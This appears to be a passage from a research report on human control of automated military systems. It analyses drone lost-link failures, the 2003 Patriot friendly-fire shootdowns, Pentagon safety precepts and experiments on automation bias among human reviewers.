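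The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) says that broken links are routine and seldom have serious consequences, since the aircraft normally circles until its operators regain control. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, lists 228 losses of large military drones worldwide from 2010 to 2018 and marks 18 (about 8 percent) as lost-link cases. The true share is probably higher, because many entries give no cause and some electrical failures also cut the link. The list leaves out lost links that ended in a safe landing, so it does not show how often the backup procedure works.

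### The lost-link procedure

Most large drones go through roughly the same steps, though the details differ.

1. **Detection.** The onboard computer expects a steady stream of valid messages and starts a timer when they stop.
2. **Waiting period.** The aircraft carries on for a set time, because a steep turn can briefly put a wing between the antenna and the satellite. With no waiting period, it would abandon its task at every such break. With a long one, it flies on uncontrolled, covering five kilometres a minute at 300 kilometres an hour.
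3. **Preset route.** The autopilot switches to a route that the crew loaded earlier, often climbing first to improve reception. The crew has to keep this route up to date, since one that was safe at take-off may later lead through a storm or across a border.
4. **Loiter.** The aircraft circles at a chosen point while the mission crew tries to reconnect, or while the crew at the airfield tries to reach it over the direct link.
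5. **Return or destruction.** If nobody reconnects, the aircraft lands by itself if it can. Otherwise it circles until its fuel runs out, or deliberately ends its flight.

The Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, carries a parachute as a last resort. Under the U.S. Air Force's *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, a Shadow that loses its link stays inside its assigned airspace, at least 500 feet above the ground. Its termination system can stop the engine and open the parachute after a catastrophic failure, loss of the uplink, or a departure from the area when the operator cannot intervene. The system does not work below 500 feet or above 2,000 feet, so a Shadow that strays at 3,000 feet would have to descend before it could use the parachute.

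A larger aircraft may crash when it loses its link. In February 2009, an electrical fault near Balad, Iraq, cut all of a Predator's communications. A preset routine then shut down the engine, as its designers intended, and the aircraft was lost. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) puts the loss at about $4.5 million, with no injuries.

Detection is harder when only the return link fails. The aircraft may still receive commands and so not start the lost-link procedure, while the operator can no longer see what it is doing. In May 2009 a Predator lost its return link and never came back to its base. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), published that September, reported that investigators had not found a crash site. Another Predator disappeared in September 2017, about 16 hours into its mission. Aviation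 Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) reported that the Air Force blamed a lost link, which the crew could not restore for "unknown reasons", and still did not know where the aircraft was.

The right automatic response also depends on the phase of flight. In September 2020, a Reaper was rolling along a runway in Kuwait after landing when it passed through the beam of another unit's ground antenna. That unit was using the wrong frequency after a change of plan, so the Reaper received two uplink signals at once and lost its link. Air Combat Command reports that the built-in procedure then tried to bring the engine to full power and take off again. The aircraft ran off the runway. Taking off again makes sense if an aircraft loses its link at flying speed, but much less sense if it is already slowing down. In another landing accident,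 a $21.5 million loss, the U.S. Air Force found that a Reaper's "high speed lost link logic" took over the engine setting three seconds after the pilot moved the throttle to idle.

The lost-link procedure also works only if the aircraft can still fly. In April 2006 a drone operated by the American border authorities crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot's console had locked up and that he had moved control to a second console without matching its levers to those on the first. One lever was set to cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The crew did not realise this and deliberately switched off the link so that the drone would climb and fly its lost-link route, but it could not climb without engine power.

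### The Reaper over Afghanistan, September 2009

At about 5.30 a.m. Kabul time on 13 September 2009, a Reaper on a combat mission hit a mountainside in northern Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's short account, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the crew had lost positive control, and the Reaper was still on course to leave Afghan airspace when a manned aircraft brought it down in a remote area. There were no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

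The New York Times reported more of the sequence the following year, drawing on leaked military documents, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) relays its account. Ground controllers in the United States lost contact with the armed Reaper and tried repeatedly to regain control as it headed for Tajikistan. As a last resort, commanders sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield, and its missile knocked out the Reaper's engine. The controller then regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered the Reaper into the mountain.

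If this account is right, the receiver, autopilot and control surfaces still worked after the missile hit, so the original fault was one that could clear, such as an interrupted signal or a program that had stopped responding, rather than a destroyed component. It is unclear whether the missile contributed to the recovery.

The Air Force said it would convene a board to investigate but has apparently not published the findings, so the cause, the fix and how long the aircraft was without control are unknown. The Nation's *The ‘Crash and Burn’ Future of Drone Warfare* lists the loss among mishaps missing from the Air Force's accident statistics.

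A working lost-link procedure should have turned the Reaper away from the border. The Register writes, without naming a source, that the aircraft failed to follow its safety protocols, and its course makes this plausible. But the crew might have loaded a bad route, or the autopilot might never have detected that the link was lost. The first problem would require stricter checks by crews and the second a better detector, but without the missing report it is unclear which is needed.

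The fighter provided a cruder kind of positive control, since it could stop the Reaper but not redirect it. It worked because it did not depend on the Reaper's radio or software. A spokesman told Smithsonian magazine (*Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*) that the order to fire came only after the crew had exhausted every option for re-establishing control. Waiting that long is risky because a drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour will cross a border 100 kilometres away in 20 minutes, and commanders must give up on the link and get a fighter into range before then. American aviation authorities had earlier dealt with a similar problem by keeping unmanned aircraft in restricted airspace or requiring a manned escort. *Special Matters*, the 1996 chapter by the Air Force's advisers, mentions both requirements. An escort is already in place when the link fails, but sending one with every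 drone would remove much of the reason for using drones.

In 2010 Air Force leaders adopted the term "remotely piloted aircraft". According to NASA's *Crash Course*, they wanted to impress on the aviation authorities that these vehicles are always under positive control. Their own 2009 statement about the Reaper contradicts that claim.

### The Fire Scout near Washington, August 2010

On 2 August 2010, operators lost the data link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland (FlightGlobal, 2010). The software should have brought it back to base. Instead, the helicopter flew north-west for about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. The operators moved to another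 ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at Webster Field, part of the same naval air station.

Accounts differ on how long the Fire Scout helicopter flew without control. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), citing CNN, gives about 20 minutes and puts the helicopter about 40 miles from the capital when it turned back. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30 minutes. Both times are consistent with the 23 miles it flew, because they imply average speeds of 69 and 46 miles an hour, and the helicopter could fly at either speed.

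The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its programmed procedures. The Register adds, without giving a source, that a command apparently arrived just as the lost-link routine was about to start and made the helicopter abandon it. This is consistent with the Navy's explanation. For instance, a program might cancel the switch to lost-link mode when it receives a late command, then fail to restart its timer. The helicopter would then hold its last course while the program waited for another command that never came.

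Such a flaw can easily go undetected through a long test programme. Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. If, to use invented figures, the link dropped once every ten hours and a command arrived at the wrong moment in one drop out of 200, there would be 100 drops in 1,000 hours and a 61 percent chance that none of them exposed the flaw. Engineers who tested the loss of the link and the flight home separately would miss it. The Air Force's advisers had described the general problem in 1996, when they argued that nobody could analyse every combination of failures.

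The Fire Scout lost both its link and the behaviour meant to cover for that loss. Normally, an operator with a link can correct faulty software, and working software can bring home an aircraft that has lost its link. If the link failed on one flight in 50 and the return routine on one in 100, and the failures were independent, both would fail on one flight in 5,000. But if The Register is right, the failing link helped cause the software failure, so the combination is much more likely than that calculation suggests. A link that repeatedly drops out and comes back would be especially dangerous, because each change is another opportunity for a badly timed command. The Reaper may have suffered the same double failure, but the evidence is much weaker.

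Equipment that still worked limited the danger. The helicopter's transponder, a radio device that identifies it to air traffic controllers, signalled that it had lost communications, and the Navy stayed in touch with the civil aviation authorities throughout. The second ground station gave the operators another way to reach the helicopter, which suggests that the link had failed on the ground rather than on board. UAS Vision, a trade news site, reports that the helicopter was almost shot down, but no plan to shoot it down appears in the Navy statements that FlightGlobal and The Register quote.

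The Navy suspended flights, corrected the software flaw that engineers had found, imposed operating restrictions and expected to resume flying in early September. Restrictions on where the helicopter may fly also give some protection against undiscovered flaws.

Operators still have to know how to use a second ground station. In a June 2011 report relayed by UAS Vision, a Pentagon official described Fire Scout operators who arrived for a pre-deployment rehearsal with only two flights beyond their classroom and simulator training. More experienced operators had to train them further.

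### What the Pentagon asks of designers

The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide* of June 2007 had covered several of these problems. It contains 30 short rules, called precepts, for people who design, buy and operate unmanned vehicles.

The Department of Defense asks that a vehicle respond only to valid commands from an "authorized entity", which can be a person or another part of the control system, including another machine. When a lost link comes back, the controller should confirm that the connection is to the intended vehicle.

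Designers should also give the authorised entity a way to abort an operation and return the vehicle to a safe state, "if possible". If the link fails or its data become corrupt, the vehicle must go into "a pre-determined and expected state and mode", which the guide does not specify. It defines a safe state as one with an acceptable risk for the situation, so an armed weapon is unsafe in transport but safe when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". The accident in Kuwait, eleven years after the one near Balad, shows why a single state would not suit every phase of flight. Under another precept, vehicles should change modes safely and verifiably, which the Fire Scout apparently failed to do.

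For weapons, the guide requires at least two separate messages in the right order before firing, each from a separate action by the authorised entity. At least one should originate outside the vehicle that launches the weapon, so a drone with no link could not begin an attack by itself. But the outside source could be another machine, and the requirement does not specify what happens if both messages arrive before the link breaks. The guide's definition of an unmanned system also excludes missiles.

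All of this was advisory. The guide compared its 30 precepts with more than 115 existing policy documents and found that 12 appeared in neither Pentagon nor service policy, including those on valid commands, aborting and the two firing messages. The policies of individual services partly covered the precept on lost links. The guide also left each programme to define positive control at higher levels of autonomy, which is probably the hardest question it raises.

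### Whether to stop or continue

The guide does not say which state a drone should enter when it loses its link, so the designer of an armed drone has to choose. If the drone breaks off its attack, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link with noise. If it continues, nobody can call it back when the order changes or the target turns out to be wrong. In the Ukraine war, jamming is now a reason to let drones finish an attack by themselves. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a rule for degraded communications.

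An aircraft that flies home after losing its link depends on navigation, which an enemy can also attack. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's link to force it onto autopilot, then sent false satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the engineer's account remains unproven. Still, an enemy who knows the lost-link procedure can try to exploit it this way.

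Whether drones should stop or continue after losing their links depends on how often an approved attack becomes wrong and how harmful a wrong attack is compared with a missed right one. Suppose 100 drones lose their links on the way to approved targets, and in two cases the attack has since become wrong, perhaps because civilians have arrived or a commander has withdrawn the order. If all the drones continue, they make 98 right attacks and two wrong ones; if all of them stop, they make none. Continuing is therefore better if a wrong attack is less than 49 times as harmful as a missed right one.

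The amount of jamming does not affect this ratio. If the enemy jams 1,000 drones instead of 100, both right and wrong attacks increase tenfold. Heavy jamming therefore makes the choice more important, but does not by itself justify continuing. The enemy will also adapt to either rule. If drones stop, it has a strong reason to jam more of them. If they continue, it has a reason to jam the link and then put out decoys, which makes more of the attacks wrong.

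The ratio depends heavily on time. If the chance that an attack becomes wrong is 1 percent in every ten minutes, the threshold is 99 after ten minutes but only about 16 after an hour. A designer can therefore let a drone continue for a limited time against a fixed target that a person has already approved, then make it break off. A missile two minutes from a bridge might reasonably carry on without a link. The StrikeStar aircraft that Air Force planners imagined in 1996 would have circled for days, and an order given at the start would have been worth very little by the end.

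## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the spring of 2003, American Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews were in principle better placed than a drone operator who has lost the link and can only wait, because their controls worked and their weapons responded to their commands. Even so, people approved the wrong shots or, by one account, set off a shot without realising it.

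### How a battery decides to fire

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and short-range missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control vehicle where a small crew watches the screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force normally decides what they may engage.

The radar detects and tracks an object. The battery's computer then classifies the object from its flight profile and other features, including its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. An IFF signal is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically with the right code. The crew is supposed to add what it knows from other sources, decide whether the rules permit an attack, and fire or hold fire. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

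Hawley, who had worked in air defence for more than 35 years, mostly as an engineering psychologist, describes the Patriot system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop), and the crew has few points at which to influence an engagement once it has begun.

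Patriot's designers adapted this mode from Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer can more easily mistake one object for another. Studies that Hawley worked on before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 suggested that its rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot some ability to hit ballistic missiles. Intercepting these is too fast and complex for a person to approve step by step, and crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident after the war and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.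 His 1992 paper warning of the danger had no effect.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion. The batteries had no general assignment to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engaged, nearly the opposite of what Safeguard's designers had in mind.

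### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew on watch for ballistic missiles saw the Tornado displayed as an anti-radiation missile heading straight towards them. The crew sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, instantly. According to the British inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

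The computer had applied its rules correctly, but the rules were too broad. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, so a descending Tornado fitted the description. The inquiry thought the rules should have covered only the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that did not trigger a cockpit warning. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working. The crew had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but could not follow it without knowing that the equipment had failed. Nobody had loaded the Patriot battery's codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the Tornado's power supply had failed, that mode would probably not have worked either.

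The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to show it the wider air picture. In the inquiry's view, a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

The three safeguards that failed together, the automatic classification, the IFF and the human crew, were hardly independent, although Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, counts them as such in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The missing IFF reply was one of the features that led the computer to classify the Tornado as a missile, and the inquiry concluded that a reply would have prevented this. When the crew then took the missing reply as a further sign of an enemy,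 it counted the same evidence twice. A missing reply also cannot distinguish a hostile missile from an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, according to US Central Command in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the lock as preparation for a launch, which the pilot prevented by firing first. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot had also misidentified his target, believing it was an enemy missile system. The Board's published summary does not specify what the battery took the F-16 for, how long its crew had to react, or whether the IFF and links were working.

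StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. The account is unconfirmed and the source is weak. If it is true, the crew was out of the loop in practice, even though the battery was set to a human-on-the-loop mode.

The lock was one of several. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the air power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that several aircrews had to manoeuvre hard and make urgent calls to airborne radar controllers to get a Patriot to break its lock.

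The F-16's shot also gives some idea of the danger feared by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The F-16's anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot radar but injured no one because, according to an official in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. This was only one hit, and losing a radar could have left troops exposed to the next ballistic missile. Still, waiting to fire may have put equipment at greater risk than the crew, and the rules of engagement could have taken that into account.

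In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy named avoiding the Patriots as one of his main concerns, UPI (2003) reported. On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed his F/A-18 near Karbala as he returned to his carrier, killing him.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's findings, one of two accounts of how this happened. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. Each report made the others more credible, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The article does not state how long the whole sequence took.

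In Hawley's account, the operators were responding to a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference, not to the F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could recheck a target before anything fired. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired at once. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for the supposed missile and found White's aircraft.

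If Central Command is right, the people in the command centre meant to fire but misjudged the target, so they needed better information and more doubt. In Hawley's account, the tactical director did not mean to fire at all, and he needed a control that did what he thought it did. A human was formally in the loop in this version, since nothing could fire until a person made a launcher ready, but that person did not know he was giving approval. The Pentagon's 2007 safety guide for unmanned systems called for two separate messages before a weapon fires, which would guard against this kind of slip.

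If Hawley's account is right, the state of White's IFF would not have mattered, because a false track has no transponder to answer a query. Better communications would not necessarily have helped either. The crew that shot down the Tornado was nearly cut off, but these batteries could talk to headquarters and used the connection to confirm one another's error. Two Patriot radars run the same software and may suffer the same interference, so the second report only weakly confirmed the first. In 1979, NORAD officers dismissed their false warning after checking with sensor sites whose data had not passed through the faulty computers, but nobody made an equivalent check in White's case.

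### Why the crews did not catch the errors

The American and British inquiries assigned blame differently. Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had shot down the Tornado in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command officials traced the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British inquiry cited the transponder failure as well as the Patriot's classification rules, its rules of engagement, the missing communications and the crew's training.

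The inquiry found that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they practised recognising standard threats more than spotting false alarms. FlightGlobal calls the operators newly trained, and the inquiry considered them fully trained, so they may well have done exactly what they had been taught. The inquiry also found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

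After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight, since the crews had followed their training and probably never knew they were shooting at an aircraft. Central Command announced no punishments. The Army's investigators also faulted the Patriot community for trusting the system without question and for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking.

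The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. It also found that the links among Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and naval air defences fell far short of what planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". It recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

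Hawley was less hopeful about the operators. He began working on the problem in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defence school, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". From his project for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the machine naively, prepared crews badly for overseeing it, and not accepted that watching an automatic system is a different job from operating one.

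People are also bad at monitoring automated systems. An operator who mostly watches has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor. Long quiet periods encourage complacency, and skills fade for lack of use. When something odd happens, the operator first has to work out what the system has been doing and why. Hawley therefore thinks more automation often calls for more training, because operators must understand the machine's rules to know when they will fail. He considers an automatic system with a poorly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automatic.

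Boredom explains only part of this. Both crews noticed the track and acted in time, but they failed to doubt what they saw. That failure had more to do with judgement and information than with alertness, so a shift rota or a louder alarm would have done little to protect the Tornado.

In the model at the start of this report, the Tornado counts as an unexpected event because it was a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, flying a path that matched a missile's. The loose rules made the chance of a wrong response to that event, m, close to 1. The human check then had to catch the error, but training had reduced its success rate, d. For an operator who always approves the system's label, d is zero. A useful check would have required only a short delay.

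Two shootdowns are not enough to estimate d across the campaign, because crews may have dismissed dozens of false tracks that no newspaper reported. Researchers need controlled experiments to measure how often people defer to a machine. But d was clearly low for errors that matched the crews' expectations. Even a very accurate system could have caused the shootdowns. If each sortie offered one chance of a mistaken attack, a system that got 99.995 percent of sorties right would still have attacked two aircraft.

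Since the war, the Army has increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley reported that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still appeared in tests when events departed from the script. His account calls for some caution because it is partly a personal story and he had a stake in showing that his 1992 paper was right. The British inquiry and the Army's own investigators had no such stake, and they agree with him about the training.

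### How far one fault can spread

Scharre accepts that people failed to prevent either shootdown, but argues that they still limited the damage because somebody could stop the firing once the error became clear. A fully autonomous weapon with the same fault would have kept firing. The damage from a faulty weapon depends on how much harm each shot can do, how fast it fires, how many missiles it carries, and how long it takes a person to stop it. Armies also have to add up the damage across all units of the same type, since those units share the same software. Scharre argues that people vary more, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake.

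Suppose a fault makes a battery loaded with 16 missiles fire twice a minute at friendly aircraft, and plenty of them are in range. These figures are invented, apart from the 60 batteries.

| Time until somebody stops the firing | Wrong shots by one battery | Wrong shots by 60 batteries with the same fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 2 | 120 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 600 |
| Nobody can stop it | 16 | 960 |

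If the battery fired four times a minute, it would waste all 16 missiles within four minutes, and an order to stop after five minutes would come too late. Even a careless human in the loop would help modestly. A crew that took a minute over each approval would halve the original rate of fire, so the battery would fire five wrong shots in five minutes instead of ten, even if the crew approved every one.

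Five minutes is a realistic figure. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The Navy's investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The captain had the authority and the communications link to stop the firing, but apparently did not understand clearly enough what was happening.

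The bottom-right cell of the table is an upper limit. All 60 batteries may have had the same loose classification rules in 2003, but the Tornado shootdown also required a dead transponder and a flight path towards a battery with poor communications. Those conditions were local, so the shared fault did not cause 60 simultaneous attacks. An enemy who understood the rules could have tried to create the conditions everywhere, which is why Scharre worries about hacking and deception as well as accidents.

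His claim about human variety is weaker than it looks in this case, because uniform training can make people fail in the same way, much as shared software does with machines. The Army taught every Patriot crew the same drills and the same trust in the system. According to Central Command, two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake within seconds of each other.

The human fail-safe also worked slowly. Scharre writes that operators quickly regained control, but the decisive steps came from higher up. Commanders put the launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown, but ten days later a Patriot still killed White. The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This ended the shootdowns, but it more or less took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission.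 Such a strict check was workable only because Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop.

### When automatic fire is the better choice

Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode, because a crew that insists on judging each missile will be overwhelmed in a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together. He therefore warns against trusting the system too little as well as too much. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons makes allowance for supervised defences of this kind.

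Patriot's record against its intended targets supports him. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements in 2003 as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or killed anyone. The Board admits that the missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as Scuds had in 1991. Large attacks have also now happened. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History* describes the defence of the Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025. General Dan Caine, the American military's most senior officer, asked his audience to imagine being the tactical director there, a first lieutenant of 25 or 26 who had waited through repeated deployments for that day.

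Removing automation would not end friendly fire either. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, though all six airmen survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that suspicion fell on a Kuwaiti fighter with a pilot on board. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* nevertheless compares the losses to the Patriot shootdowns.

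It is sensible to choose the firing mode according to the attack. Automatic fire makes sense when most of the objects on the screen are hostile and time is short, but much less sense when there are thousands of friendly flights for each missile. Dividing the modes by type of target, however, would not have saved White, because the crew that shot him down had left automatic fire on only for ballistic missiles and the system classified his plane as one.

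Scharre prefers a different division of labour, modelled on C-RAM, the Army's defence against rockets and mortar shells. Its computer tracks incoming rounds and automatically marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. C-RAM has a somewhat easier task than Patriot, however, because it defends a single base against objects that look quite unlike aircraft. If its no-fire zones depend on transponders, an aircraft whose transponder has failed would still have to rely on the operator.

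Hawley compares Patriot units with air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, which manage dangerous, unpredictable work with few accidents. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. Their people stay wary even when everything seems normal, look for small errors before they grow, and spend long enough in the job to know it well. He thought Patriot units met none of this standard in 2003 and still fell short in 2017. Even the organisations he cites find it hard to maintain. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* recounts that the carrier Harry S. Truman, which the Gettysburg was escorting, later lost one Super Hornet that fell off the deck and another that went over the side on landing.

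### Whether human control had become meaningless

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, draw a stronger conclusion than Hawley or Scharre. They catalogued the automatic features of 28 air defence systems and studied in detail four, including the Patriot, that had shot down civilian or friendly military aircraft. They argue that human control over particular decisions to fire has become meaningless in two ways. First, operators cannot really deliberate, because the systems work too fast, the tasks are too complex and the demands on operators are too great. Second, armies have delegated more and more functions to the systems over the decades, until a nominal human role seems normal.

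They propose three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. The 2003 crews met none of these very well. By Hawley's account, the tactical director did not know or had forgotten what "ready" would do. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture and had about a minute to question the system's classification. Both crews had learned to trust those classifications.

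The conditions describe the failures well, but they do not show that control was meaningless. The Patriot crew had the power to delay firing, and the British inquiry thought that the Tornado would probably have survived if they had done so. The crew therefore had real control but used it badly, and two people died. Tighter classification rules or a working data link would have made the crew more likely to use that control well. The claim that control was meaningless fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, at least on Hawley's account, because an officer who does not know that his order will fire a missile has no meaningful control over that shot.

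The four cases also cannot show how often operators prevented a mistaken shootdown, because all four systems shot down the wrong aircraft and a prevented shootdown leaves no wreckage to study. Patriot's history better supports the claim of a gradual decline, since the Army went from advising against automatic mode in 1984 to relying on it in 1991 and 2003. But the Air Force reversed the trend within days of White's death by taking over the authority to fire, and it still held that authority in 2017.

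Bode and Watts want international law to make the three conditions a strict limit on autonomous weapons, and they treat human control at the moment of use as the decisive one. The Patriot case supports them when the targets are aircraft. But a rule that required an operator to examine each target could forbid the automatic mode that protected troops from ballistic missiles in 2003. The requirement for human control could still be met if commanders examined the situation beforehand, switched automatic fire on only while an attack was likely, and kept friendly aircraft out of the area. Commanders would then control when and where the system could fire, instead of each shot. This would have protected White only if someone had closed the airspace over Karbala to his flight.

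## Whether people catch the errors of targeting systems

Two Patriot shootdowns are too few to estimate the model's d, the share of a machine's errors that people catch. Experiments can give a better estimate because the experimenter decides which of the machine's answers are wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by approving an attack on a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Omissions are probably harder to prevent, since the reviewer has no particular output to question.

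People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A high d is therefore not enough to show that a reviewer is useful, since a reviewer who rejected every target would have a perfect d but would also reject all the valid ones.

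To do better than that, a reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence behind the machine's conclusion, and some of that evidence has to come from outside the machine. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, which is weak if commanders expect a fixed number of targets a day. The reviewer must also have a reasonable chance of being right when the machine is wrong, a condition that many people in the largest experiment did not meet.

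### Experiments on automation bias

The engineer Mary Cummings tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and allocating them to targets. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* reports that operators who only had to approve the computer's choice were significantly less accurate when that choice was wrong. It gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the drop in accuracy, so it provides no value for d.

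*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft and could not see all its features clearly. In most rounds, they answered, received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

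Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Roughly half of the advice was right and some of the changes were improvements, so this figure is not an error rate. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The result for people with the most background is less certain, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI background, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

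Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate of changes by less than two percentage points. Evidence about the system's integrity hardly affected how much the participants as a whole relied on it.

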